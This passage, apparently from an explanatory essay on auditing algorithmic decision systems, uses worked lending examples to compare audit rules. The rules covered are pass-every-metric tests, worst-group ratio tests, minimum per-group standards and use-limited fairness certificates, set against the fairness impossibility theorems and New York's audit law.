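| FPR | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.30 (0.27–0.33) |
| PPV | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) |

The impossibility theorems don't rule out this table, because it doesn't require any of the rates to be equal. A reader can see that the error rates match and that borrowers in group B default much more often. But the table has no overall verdict, and a small company that buys a hiring tool may not know how to interpret it. Someone also has to choose the rows, and a table with only one kind of rate, as under New York's law, can leave out a lot.

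Requiring a pass on every metric gives a verdict without letting a good result offset a bad one. The theorems apply in full to this rule, and even with a tolerance, very few results may pass. Suppose the lender treats group A as before and no gap between the groups in TPR, FPR, PPV or approval rate may exceed 0.10. The lender then passes only if it approves exactly 400 people in group B, of whom exactly 240 repay. That gives group B a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.23, so the model would have to predict better for group B than for group A.

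More tests also mean more failures by chance. In the earlier example with 100 defaulters in each group, a perfectly equal lender has a 12% chance of failing one test. If it takes five such tests and their errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of failing at least one.

A worst-group rule uses only the worst group's result. Watkins and colleagues give a formula that divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's and reports the lowest result. In the earlier caste example, the lender approved 72% of OBC applicants who would repay and 50% of Adivasi ones. Applying the formula to these TPRs gives 0.69, which reveals a gap that merging the groups had hidden. However, the smallest group often produces the worst figure by chance.

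A worst-group rule based on ratios is subject to the theorems, like any other demand for near equality. If Aequitas's band of 0.8 to 1.25 applied to TPR, FPR and PPV, then P, E and C would all fail. An employer or lender can also meet a ratio requirement by treating the best-off group worse.

A minimum standard for every group avoids both problems. The theorems rule out equality, but they allow a TPR and a PPV of at least 0.60 in both groups. Refusing more good applicants from group A would not help the lender meet that standard. But the standard would allow gaps that many people consider unfair. Classifier P passes, although applicants who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Where prediction is difficult or the outcome is rare, even a modest minimum for PPV may be impossible to meet.

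The last option is a certificate limited to a named use, criterion, population and date. For classifier P, it might state that among personal-loan applicants to this lender between January and June 2026, approvals were equally reliable in groups A and B to within 0.05, and that the FPRs differed by 0.17. The theorems allow this, since one criterion can hold while another fails. If the certificate left out the failed criterion, the lender could pick whichever test it passes, as Meding and Hagendorff warned.

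*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a similar approach for New York's law. The auditor checks a system against specific criteria for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The audit covers governance and risk because a ratio alone misses much of the harm a biased system can do.

A limited certificate is harder to use than a score. A buyer can't use it to rank two vendors that were tested on different populations, and a bank in another region would need a new test. Advertisers would probably shorten it to "certified fair". The certificate would also go out of date quickly. New York's audits are valid for a year, but a lender could change its decision threshold the day after an audit.
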